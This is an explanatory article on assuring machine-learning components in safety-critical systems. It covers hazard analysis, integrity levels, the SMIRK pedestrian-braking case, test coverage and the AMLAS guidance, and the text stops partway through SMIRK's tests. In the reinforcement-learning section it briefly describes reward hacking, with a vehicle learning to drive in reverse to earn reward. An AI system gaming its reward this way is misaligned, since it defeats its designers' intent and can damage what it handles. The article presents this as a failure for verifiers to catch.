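# Assuring machine learning in safety-critical cyber-physical systems

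## Safety functions, integrity levels and learned components

Assurance is the part of safety engineering that shows, by argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Much of it concerns cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as a car, an aircraft or a robot. Established methods have a good record. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the fatality risk for jet airliners in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, someone who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

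Engineers built that record on software whose rules people had written and could explain. Manufacturers now also install learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Most are neural networks, which are large arrangements of simple arithmetic units with numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. A neural network can find a pedestrian in a camera image, which hand-written rules do poorly, but nobody can yet explain how it works in the detail that the established methods rely on.

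### Harm, hazards and failures

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so very rare reactor meltdowns and frequent car crashes both pose risk. No system has zero risk. The National Academies treat a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level, which is the level society accepts for that particular use. This level depends on context, so the same aeroplane may have different limits in airline service and in an air force.

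*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, such as a car closing on a pedestrian without slowing. A fault is a defect in the system, such as a cracked solder joint or a wrong line of code, and can have no effect for years. A failure is an event in which a component stops working as intended. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US guidance on certifying large aeroplanes, counts both malfunction and loss of function as failures. A safety function is a function whose correct operation keeps the risk of injury acceptably low, such as emergency braking.

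### A car that must brake for a pedestrian

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, and presents the safety argument for its learned component. The software is also public. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle. The system is a useful example because readers can follow it from end to end.

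A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. Ordinary code calculates the time to collision from their relative speeds, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes course or speed. If that time drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If it is classified as a pedestrian, a second learned component, an anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not in midair. When the combined confidence exceeds a threshold, the last module signals the brakes, always at full power.

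Bloomfield and Rushby divide most systems of this kind into a perception part and an action part. The perception part turns sensor data into a world model, which is the system's running estimate of its surroundings, such as the positions of other road users. The action part uses that model to plan a response and then operates the controls. SMIRK's world model contains only an object, its motion, and whether it is judged to be a person. A self-driving car needs a much more detailed model because it has to estimate what each object is to project where it will go next.

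Learned components are used mainly in perception, though designers can use them for planning too. In SMIRK, a neural network recognizes the pedestrian, and conventional code then uses a threshold to decide whether to brake. If the network misses the pedestrian, she is absent from the world model, and even fault-free planning software will drive straight on.

### From hazard to safety requirement

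A hazard analysis starts by listing what could go wrong. Engineers then judge how likely and how severe each outcome is, choose measures to remove or reduce it, and write those measures as safety requirements. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues held a workshop with every partner organisation and identified two kinds of hazard: the system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard when nobody is there, which they call ghost braking.

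The team rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and that of ghost braking, in which the car suddenly brakes for nothing, as high. They also rated controllability, the chance that the driver can still prevent the harm. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking. This reasoning assumes that the driver is watching the road. Without such a driver, the risk from a missed pedestrian would no longer be mitigated in this way.

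Both hazards feed into a single requirement, that SMIRK shall begin emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" guards against missed pedestrians and the "only if" against ghosts. The team then broke this down into targets for the recognition component, among them:

- an accuracy of 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres;
- a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres;
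- false detections in no more than 0.1% of images;
- in 99% of five-image sequences, no pedestrian missed in more than one image;
- an estimated position within 50 centimetres of the true one.

The distances are consistent with the timing, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres an hour covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages are harder to relate to safety because they are calculated over images, while the risk to a pedestrian depends on whether the car stops.

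### Integrity levels

An integrity level sets how much rigour is needed to show that a function does what its requirements specify, and the level rises with the harm that a failure could cause. General industry uses the safety integrity level (SIL) of the IEC 61508 standard, and car makers use the automotive version (ASIL) of ISO 26262. Aviation uses the development assurance level (DAL), in which A is the strictest grade.

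| Rank within each scheme | SIL: dangerous failures per hour | ASIL: no failure rate defines the grade | DAL: worst effect, and its allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | SIL 4: 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | ASIL D | DAL A: catastrophic, about 10⁻⁹ or less |
| | SIL 3: 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | ASIL C | DAL B: hazardous, about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| | SIL 2: 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | ASIL B | DAL C: major, about 10⁻⁵ or less |
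| Least strict | SIL 1: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | ASIL A | DAL D: minor, about 10⁻³ or less |
| No safety grade | none | QM (ordinary quality management) | DAL E: no safety effect, no target |

The rows show rank only. They do not make the entries equivalent, and published comparisons usually put ASIL D beside SIL 3.

The SIL figures apply to functions that operate continuously or are needed more than once a year. At SIL 3, they allow at most one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of operation. For functions needed less often, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability that the function fails when needed. The SIL 3 range for this probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

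An ASIL is based on a judgement of three factors: the severity of the possible injury, the driver's ability to control the situation, and exposure, which is the proportion of time the vehicle spends in situations where the hazard could arise. Loss of braking on all wheels is typically rated ASIL D, failed brake lights ASIL B, and failed tail lights ASIL A.

In aviation, the numerical targets apply to failure conditions, meaning effects on the aircraft and the people in it, while the letter of the assurance level sets the rigour of the development work. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the target of one in a billion per hour to an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective equally among them leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.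 The hundred is an assumption, and the result is best read as a budget for each condition rather than a measured rate.

### Random failures and design faults

These numbers fit some failures much better than others. They work well for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out radar chip, a corroded connector or a flipped memory cell, because engineers can estimate the failure rates from tests and field returns and combine them arithmetically. Redundancy also helps against these failures, since two radars that fail independently will rarely be out at the same time.

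Systematic faults come from mistakes in requirements, design or implementation, not from wear. A wrong formula for braking distance produces the wrong answer every time the triggering conditions occur, in every car of that model, and a second computer with the same software produces the same wrong answer. The failure rate for such a fault would be the rate at which those conditions occur, which is seldom known in advance.

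Engineers therefore control systematic faults mainly through process. For simple equipment, the FAA still accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex or highly integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. For these systems, the FAA relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. The worse the potential effect of a failure, the more of this work the applicant must do. So a high integrity level requires both a low rate of random failure and a strict development process, and the strictness of that process cannot be reduced to a number.

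A network's error on an image is a systematic failure, because no part has broken and the same weights will produce the same error on that image again.

### The V-model and the assurance case

The process usually takes the shape of a V. Down the left arm, engineers turn requirements for the whole system into an architecture and then into specifications for each component. They write the code at the bottom. Up the right arm, they test each component, then the assembled parts, then the complete system, checking each against the level of design opposite it. This arrangement is meant to catch mistakes early, since an error in the requirements costs far more to fix once the product exists.

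Verification checks whether the team built the system according to its specification, while validation checks whether the specification was right. SMIRK's developers did some validation when they calculated braking distances at various speeds to see whether four seconds was a sensible threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification into three tasks: showing that the specification meets the requirements, that the implementation meets the specification, and that anything else in the product is harmless. The last task is needed because a program that uses only a few trigonometric functions may well include an entire software library.

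An assurance case organises the many documents this work produces into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers often call it a "safety case" when safety is the only concern. The top-level claim might be that the car's pedestrian detection is acceptably safe on certain roads. Narrower claims should together establish the top-level one, and they are supported by evidence such as test results, analyses and inspection reports. This structure lets an assessor find and challenge a weak step, but it does not guarantee that the argument is sound.

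Borg and colleagues assembled such a case for SMIRK's recognition component from 34 documents and other items, covering its requirements, training data, training, testing and installation. They concluded that even a deliberately minimal system needs a large safety case.

### Operating domain, frozen models and continuing learning

That definition depends heavily on the words "for a stated use". An operating domain is the set of conditions for which a system is designed, including places, weather, speeds and traffic. SMIRK's is very narrow. The car drives at no more than 70 kilometres an hour on a single-lane rural road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with the sun overhead and clean sensors. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The safety case does not cover snow, a second pedestrian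 or a person lying on the road, because they fall outside this domain.

A learned component on the road may differ from the one engineers tested, depending on whether it keeps learning in use. With a frozen model, developers fix the weights after training, so every car runs the version they tested. A model with continuing learning keeps adjusting its weights in use, so its behaviour can drift away from what the tests established. SMIRK's detector is frozen. The team trained it on three of the simulator's pedestrian figures, all adults, and kept three others, including a child and a construction worker, for the final tests.

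A frozen network can become outdated as its environment changes. The National Academies observe that many of these systems operate in open worlds, where they will meet new kinds of object even inside their operating domain. When a new kind of vehicle appears, developers have to collect data on it, retrain the perception software and adjust the planning. The car does not have to learn as it drives, because the manufacturer can retrain the network in-house, test the new version and release it frozen. With each release, however, the manufacturer has to reassess how much of the old evidence still holds.

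Engineers disagree about how to assure even a frozen network, and they have proposed five approaches. Some would assure the learned component itself, by controlling its data, training and testing closely enough to justify trust in it. Others would place little trust in it and guard it with simpler software that can override it. Designers who doubt that simple software can perceive enough would combine several diverse networks, in the hope that they seldom fail together. Those with a fleet already on the road can use its operating record to judge the whole system by how often it crashes. The most cautious would use machine learning first in functions whose failure does little harm, and extend its role as they gain experience.

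## Why the usual safety argument fails for a learned component

Several steps of the conventional safety argument fail for a trained network, and all five approaches respond to this problem. In the conventional argument, engineers derive requirements from hazards and trace each part of the design to a requirement. They then show that their tests exercised the whole program and that the product they ship is the one they tested.

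SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE jointly issued *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns" that assesses whether existing standards for safety-critical aviation systems are compatible with typical machine-learning development. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report its conclusion that traditional development assurance is not sufficient on its own. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so this judgement comes from companies that want to get learned components certified.

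### A specification made of examples

Conventional verification compares a program with a written specification. This works for SMIRK's timing rule, because "less than four seconds to collision" gives a definite answer for every distance and speed. A specification for the network would have to state which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) that rules can capture a human category like "pedestrian" only in part.

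*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) shows the limits of rules for identifying pedestrians. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule misses a person in a wheelchair and anyone whose head is hidden. A rule that excludes anything eight feet tall or more is safe enough, but most shorter objects are not pedestrians either. The rules also use words such as "leg" and "torso", which nobody can fully define in pixels.

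So developers supply labelled images instead. The National Academies treat these examples as the network's specification, and note that it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Unlike a written rule, which can cover infinitely many cases, a set of images covers only the cases it contains. For all other cases, safety depends on assuming that the network responds smoothly, so that an input between two training examples gets a response between theirs. If the network recognises a woman in full sun and in full shade, it should recognise her in half shade. Training makes this likely but does not guarantee it.

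Sometimes a cruder requirement avoids the problem. Engineers can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it using radar or lidar (a laser rangefinder), and a car that stops for every obstacle will also stop for pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that developers use machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot meet the requirement. A cruder requirement would not work for SMIRK, because full braking for a cardboard box would violate the "only if" in its requirement.

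### Weights that nobody can trace

In conventional software, a reviewer can point to a line of code and ask which requirement it serves. A network has no line for "recognise people in wheelchairs". If the network has this ability at all, it is spread over many weights that are also used to recognise everyone else. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this as a break in traceability, because people cannot interpret the weights and so cannot link them directly to requirements.

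Without that link, engineers lose the most direct way to find a mistake before it causes a failure. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer who could read a pedestrian classifier would spot bad logic even without a specification, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. Some tools explain individual decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result. Others learn to produce the reasons a person might give. Salay and Czarnecki reject these reasons as safety evidence because they do not reflect how the network reached its answer.

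Retraining a network may also make what engineers have learned about its internals useless. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki note that training can produce a different network even from the same data, and that two networks may behave alike while differing greatly inside.

### How much of the car standard still applied

These authors also quantified the effects of the two obstacles. Their analyses, from 2017 and 2018, concern the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, so the figures do not describe the current rules.

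The 2017 analysis found 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them for individual components. About 40% of the 34 made no sense for a learned component. For example, one forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, but a network has no such variable names. Others, including tests with boundary values, applied unchanged. Engineers could also change weights at random as a form of fault injection, which means deliberately damaging a component to see what happens. Techniques such as the walk-through, in which reviewers step through the code together, would have needed adapting.

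In their 2018 analysis, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods, weighted each by how strongly the standard recommended it, and calculated the share that would remain usable if engineers lacked either a specification or a readable implementation.

| What engineers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation but no specification | 50% | 52% |
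| A specification but no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian-detection network has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. On these figures, at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods could still apply. The calculation measures how well the standard fitted the technology, not how dangerous the resulting car would be, but it explains why so much later work concentrates on testing.

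### Coverage that one test can complete

Testers of conventional software measure structural coverage, the share of the program their tests have run. If no test reaches a line, either a test is missing or the line serves no requirement. The most demanding coverage measure in ISO 26262, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. For SMIRK, one such test would present a detection that passes every check except physical plausibility, and confirm that the car does not brake.

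A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and every image passes through the same lines. The network's ability to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post comes from its weights, which code coverage does not measure. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code in each of 15 networks.

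*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. With the threshold at 0.75, ten inputs covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in three driving networks, so testers could at least use the measure to distinguish a small test set from a thorough one.

Later results on neuron coverage were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports finding unusual behaviour even after coverage had reached 100%. The choice of activation threshold may explain part of the difference from *DeepXplore*, where coverage fell as the threshold rose. The main criticism, given in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), is that the measure treats a neuron as either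 on or off and ignores both the strength of its output and its relation to other neurons. For example, a test set of standing adults might activate every neuron in a pedestrian detector that still misses a crouching child.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) transfers badly to neural networks. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) finds full coverage either trivial or intractable, depending on the activation function. Neurons that use the smooth tanh curve contain no branches, so one test is enough. A ReLU neuron acts as a branch because it outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, so the number of possible branch combinations doubles with each neuron added.

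Researchers have therefore devised versions of MC/DC that treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that regulators are more likely to adopt measures that resemble the established ones. But *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found that an MC/DC-style measure tended to give lower scores to test sets with more adversarial inputs, which are images altered to make the network fail. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images each, coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs. This small experiment used one network and one method of attack, and deliberate alterations are a poor stand-in for ordinary road hazards. Still, the result does not support the idea that higher coverage means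 a more thorough test.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) catalogues many further measures, based on groups of neurons, whole layers or paths through several layers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, Neural Coverage, which scores how widely the neurons' outputs vary across the tests. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, for a variance of 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls even though more tests have been run.

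As proposed, Neural Coverage counts only tests that raise the score, so the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 in one order and 100 in another. Kim and colleagues found that order could lower the score by up to 10.42% in their experiments. The measure also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Better arithmetic might fix these defects, but the main difficulty would remain. A branch in ordinary code usually exists because a programmer had a case in mind, and testing the branch tests that case. Nobody assigns a case to a neuron, so full neuron coverage does not show that the tests covered the cases that matter on the road.

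### Average accuracy and rare cases

With coverage weakened, the safety argument depends more on measured accuracy. The National Academies find that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors cannot detect everything and partly because the learning is statistical. They conclude that perception systems built this way will never be perfect.

This fits badly with how engineers normally treat software. On Salay and Czarnecki's reading of ISO 26262, every test failure is serious, at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate a known error. Developers of neural networks normally expect some test failures and set a limit on them, such as the 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres that SMIRK may miss.

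A network can meet a limit on its average miss rate and still miss many of the people in a small group. Suppose it misses 2% of pedestrians on foot and 50% of those in wheelchairs, and that wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians in the test images. The overall miss rate is then about 2.5%, well within SMIRK's limit. Training tends to produce this pattern because it reduces the total error, and common cases contribute most to that total. The National Academies cite the discounting of rare events as one reason current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards.

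Repeated images also compensate for the average miss rate less than one might hope. If misses in successive images were independent, a 7% miss rate would give five misses in a row about twice in a million sequences. But successive images of the same pedestrian look nearly identical and the same weights process all of them, so whatever made the network miss her in the first image is probably still there in the fifth.

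Deliberate interference exposes a much larger gap between average and worst-case performance. The National Academies report that researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70% on RobustBench, an established benchmark that measures how well image classifiers withstand adversarial alterations. The benchmark uses general images, so this figure does not estimate how often a car would miss a pedestrian. However, other groups have fooled vision systems in the physical world with stickers.

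### Gaps, wrong labels and accidental clues

If the training images are the specification, a fault in them is a fault in the specification. The simplest fault is a gap, such as the absence of children from SMIRK's training images. SMIRK's developers knew about this gap and tested with a child, but developers cannot deliberately test for a gap they have not noticed.

Labels also introduce errors. For each training image, an annotator draws a box around every object and names it. If the annotator overlooks a pedestrian beside a parked van, training pushes the network towards treating her as background. If the same mistake occurs in a test image, the test counts a correct detection of the pedestrian as an error.

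A network may also learn a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A pedestrian detector could learn to rely on the stripes of a crossing in the same way, if most of the people in its training images were using one. A test set collected on the same streets would contain the same coincidence, so the network would pass. It would perform worst on people crossing where there are no stripes and drivers do not expect them.

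For this reason, Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to establish both that a test passed and why. One way to find out why, which the National Academies recommend, is to change the background and see whether the answer changes. Engineers can check for the stripes this way once they have thought of them, but a clue that nobody suspects is harder to find.

### Three causes of distribution shift

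A test result applies to conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use, weakens the test result even when the network and the labels are sound. The National Academies distinguish three causes.

- *Undercovered conditions.* The training data may neglect part of the operating domain. Their example is a system trained on clear pictures of stop signs, which would have difficulty with signs photographed in harsh conditions. A pedestrian detector trained mostly in dry daylight may fail in rain at dusk, even if its makers approved it for both.
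- *Simulation.* Developers often simulate scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. The network may then learn features of the simulated child that real children lack. SMIRK has only ever seen simulated people, so its test results say little about real ones.
- *Changed frequencies.* Rare cases may become common. If the car with a 2.5% miss rate moves to a district around a hospital, where one pedestrian in five uses a wheelchair, its miss rate rises to 11.6%, although the network is the same and misses the same proportion of each group.

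The last cause is easy to overlook because each image on its own may be ordinary. A detector of unfamiliar images might not raise an alarm, since the network had seen wheelchairs in training.

More data helps with all three, but developers have to know which variations to collect. The National Academies point out that the validity of a learned component depends on the assumption that the training data contain all the important kinds of variation, and that nobody can fully check this before deployment. A conventional safety case also depends on assumptions about the environment, but engineers can usually list them, whereas a network may depend on things in its surroundings that nobody thought to list.

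### The installed network and the trained one

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for the smaller processor in the vehicle. The conversion may round the weights to fewer digits, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order, which also changes the rounding. Most of these differences are tiny. But if SMIRK braked only at a confidence of 0.500 or higher, it would not brake for a pedestrian who scored 0.498 in the car, even if the same pedestrian had scored 0.502 on the training computer.

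In *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bezzecchi and colleagues call this deployment divergence. The term includes effects on timing, since developers have to adapt the software to a device with less computing power. Even a correct detection may come too late to help a pedestrian.

This is the easiest of the broken links to repair. ISO 26262 already required a test environment as close as possible to the target, and Salay and Czarnecki considered the rule at least as important for learned components. Engineers can repeat the tests with the converted network running on the vehicle's own processor.

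### Determinism does not solve the problem

The evidence suggests that machine learning is difficult to certify mainly because it depends on data and lacks formal guarantees. Many accounts also blame non-determinism, which fits the evidence less well. For example, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists "inherent non-determinism" alongside the other two features.

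A system is deterministic if the same input, in the same state, always gives the same output. A frozen network can meet this definition because it performs fixed arithmetic with fixed weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the outputs of learned systems are "neither random nor unpredictable". Some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which can cause slight differences between runs, but engineers can often fix the order, although this slows the computation.

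Training involves randomness, and different starting weights can produce different networks. This makes it harder to reproduce a result or reuse evidence after an update. However, the assessor has to judge the one network that the manufacturer froze and installed, and randomness in training does not make that network behave randomly.

Even if engineers remove all randomness from the network, so that it always misses a certain pedestrian in a certain light, they still have no complete specification to check it against and no readable logic in which to find the mistake. They can run the network to see its output for any image they already have, but they cannot predict whether it will be right about the next pedestrian.

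Nor does randomness by itself prevent assurance, since engineers routinely handle random hardware failures such as a worn-out radar chip.

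## The case for assuring the learned component itself

Engineers who want to assure the learned component itself accept that nobody can interpret a network's weights, so they propose to control the human work that goes into the network. People choose the data, label the images, write the training code, design the tests and install the result, and others can check each step for mistakes. If one team does this work with enough discipline, and an independent team then tries hard to make the network fail and cannot, engineers can have some confidence in the component itself.

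They add that for perception, there is no alternative to assuring the network itself. Manufacturers use a network to find pedestrians because nobody can write rules that do it well, and simpler software meant to check the network would have to find them too. Bezzecchi and colleagues give a similar reason for using machine learning in aircraft, where conventional engineering cannot readily solve problems such as perception in poor visibility.

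### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed this position for aircraft in two concept papers, which set out the evidence it expects from manufacturers. Their central term is learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected. The resulting component has to meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities".

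The part about finding and correcting errors closely follows the older definition of development assurance, but generalisation and robustness are additions. A network generalises if it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data, and it is robust if it still performs well when the input is noisy or slightly changed.

EASA keeps the V-model for the system as a whole and adds a second V beneath it for learning, which together make a W. On the way down the learning V, developers turn the component's requirements into requirements for data, then collect the data and train the network. On the way up, they verify the trained network, convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives along this path:

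- *Data quality.* Applicants define how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and check the data against those definitions.
- *Performance.* They choose suitable measures and test the network on independent data that reflect operating conditions.
- *Generalisation.* They give quantified bounds on how well the network will do on new inputs.
- *Robustness.* They examine how it responds to noise, small disturbances and abnormal situations.
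- *Deployment.* They document every change between the trained network and the installed one, and demonstrate that none of them degrades its behaviour.

EASA also expects applicants to record how they produced each version of the network, from raw data to final weights, so that an investigator can trace an anomaly to its cause. Where engineers cannot fully understand a network's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. For now it will accept learned components only below the two strictest assurance levels.

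### Why a generalisation bound is hard to use

Of these objectives, the bound on generalisation comes closest to a mathematical guarantee. It is an upper limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than it did in training.

One standard bound starts with a single network, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its error rate on *n* independent images may be lower than its true error rate by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a basic result in probability, limits the chance that the gap exceeds ε to e^(−2nε²). Training, however, selects one network from *N* possible ones, and may select it because it happens to suit those particular images. The chance that at least one of the *N* has a gap larger than ε is at most *N* times as great. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

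true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

SMIRK's pedestrian detector has about 7.5 million weights, stored in about 14 megabytes, or roughly 16 bits each, so about 2 to the power of 120 million different networks are possible. The team trained it on roughly 111,000 images. The table applies the bound to this network and to two much smaller ones, using the same number of images and 95% confidence for each.

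| Weights | ln N | Margin added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,100 | 7 percentage points |
| 1,000 | about 11,000 | 22 percentage points |
| 7.5 million (SMIRK) | about 83 million | 1,930 percentage points |

An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound for SMIRK excludes no possible error rate. The team would need over 400 billion independent training images to reduce the margin to one percentage point. The guarantee is usable for the network with 100 weights, but that network could hardly recognise a person in a photograph.

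The result is so poor because the bound has to hold for every network that 7.5 million weights can encode, including one that memorises the training images and does no better than chance on any others. Training usually finds a much better network, but the formula doesn't account for this. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, for instance from how far a trained network can be compressed, but for large networks these also tend to be much looser than the measured performance.

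Testers get a much smaller margin by measuring a frozen network on images not used to train it, because *N* is then 1. For the 208,884 images in SMIRK's final test, the margin is 0.3 percentage points. Successive images of the same pedestrian are not independent, though, and treating each of the roughly 1,900 simulated scenes as one observation gives a margin of 2.8 points. Even that is optimistic, because the team laid the scenes out on a grid rather than drawing them at random. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, since it covers only inputs from the same source as the test data. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to meet EASA's objective with both theory and extensive testing. Judging by these margins, applicants will have to rely mostly on testing.

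### The six stages of AMLAS

An applicant still has to turn all this material into an argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) offers a method for doing so, developed at the University of York for use in any industry. AMLAS has six stages, and each ends with a template argument that engineers complete with their own evidence. Car makers also have their own specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800.

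1. *Scoping.* Engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet. In one example, it must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. This ties the component's case to the hazards of the whole car. If a conventional component provides redundancy, engineers may ask less of the learned one.
2. *Safety requirements.* They translate these demands into quantities that they can measure on a network, such as how tightly a box must fit around a pedestrian. Experts then review whether meeting the numbers would control the hazard, and their reasons go into the case.
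3. *Data.* Engineers specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and justify any gaps.
4. *Learning.* Developers train several candidate networks, test them and select one. A log of their decisions lets an assessor see why they chose that network and what they gave up for it.
5. *Verification.* An independent team looks for realistic ways to make the network fail, using data that the developers have never seen. It may add mathematical proofs of some properties.
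6. *Deployment.* Engineers install the network, test the whole system in realistic scenarios and record the errors they expect. They also have to show that the system can tolerate those errors, and monitor assumptions such as daylight while it runs.

In the fifth stage, developers are not told which images the network failed on. Otherwise they could train it to pass on exactly those images and leave the general weakness in place.

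Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies heavily on judgement. They consider a classifier for 43 road signs under seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction. These factors alone give 16,856 combinations, and they accept that complete coverage is not achievable for most practical systems. Engineers therefore have to argue that the missing combinations do not matter. The method also takes the acceptable level of risk as given, so a finished AMLAS case depends on other people having set the system's requirements correctly.

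Some of the suggested remedies need as much scrutiny as the network. One example in the guidance takes a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of images and has the system use the majority result from several consecutive images. This would raise the accuracy to about 94% with five images if the errors were independent, but errors in consecutive images seldom are.

### Components that learn by trial and error

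AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning, in which developers train a network on examples prepared in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward, so it generates its own data as it learns. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of the method for such programs.

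The main change is in the data stage, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. Developers usually train in a simulator, so they have to show that the simulator is accurate and covers the operating domain. The safety requirements apply to sequences of actions, because a single steering command is seldom safe or unsafe in isolation. For the same reason, engineers log the sequence of states that led to an error.

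Verifiers also have to check more than the reward, because a program can earn a high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want (reward hacking). For example, a delivery vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its load.

Imrie and colleagues try the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and spending little time in unsafe zones. The developers' 1,000 trials met all the requirements. The verifiers then ran 500 trials from random positions and 250 that started 20 to 30 centimetres from the obstacle.

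| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reach the goal | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise the developers to return to the planning stage. The method worked as intended here, since the independent team found a weakness that the average did not show.

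The passes are less convincing. With 500 trials, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time spent in them to 20 steps, but the verifiers compared that limit with an average over all missions. That average was 15.5, so many missions could still have spent well over 20 steps in unsafe zones.

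### The SMIRK safety case

Borg and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to SMIRK's pedestrian recognition and published the code, the data and the argument. They added robustness requirements to the numerical targets. The component had to recognise upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. The requirements on size and appearance came from a formal inspection, in which reviewers read the document separately and then compared findings.

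The simulator had eight pedestrian figures. For each, the team scripted 616 scenes with different speeds, directions and distances, 4,928 in all. Another 100 scenes contained spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids or cylinders, for which the car must not brake. One of the eight figures was a child, a proportion close to the 12% of pedestrian deaths in Sweden that are of people under 20. But the team reserved the child figure for the final tests, so only the collection as a whole has this balance.

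Engineers from a partner company that had no part in developing the network ran those tests. They tested the pedestrian detector alone and with the anomaly detector, which rejects objects that do not resemble the training data.

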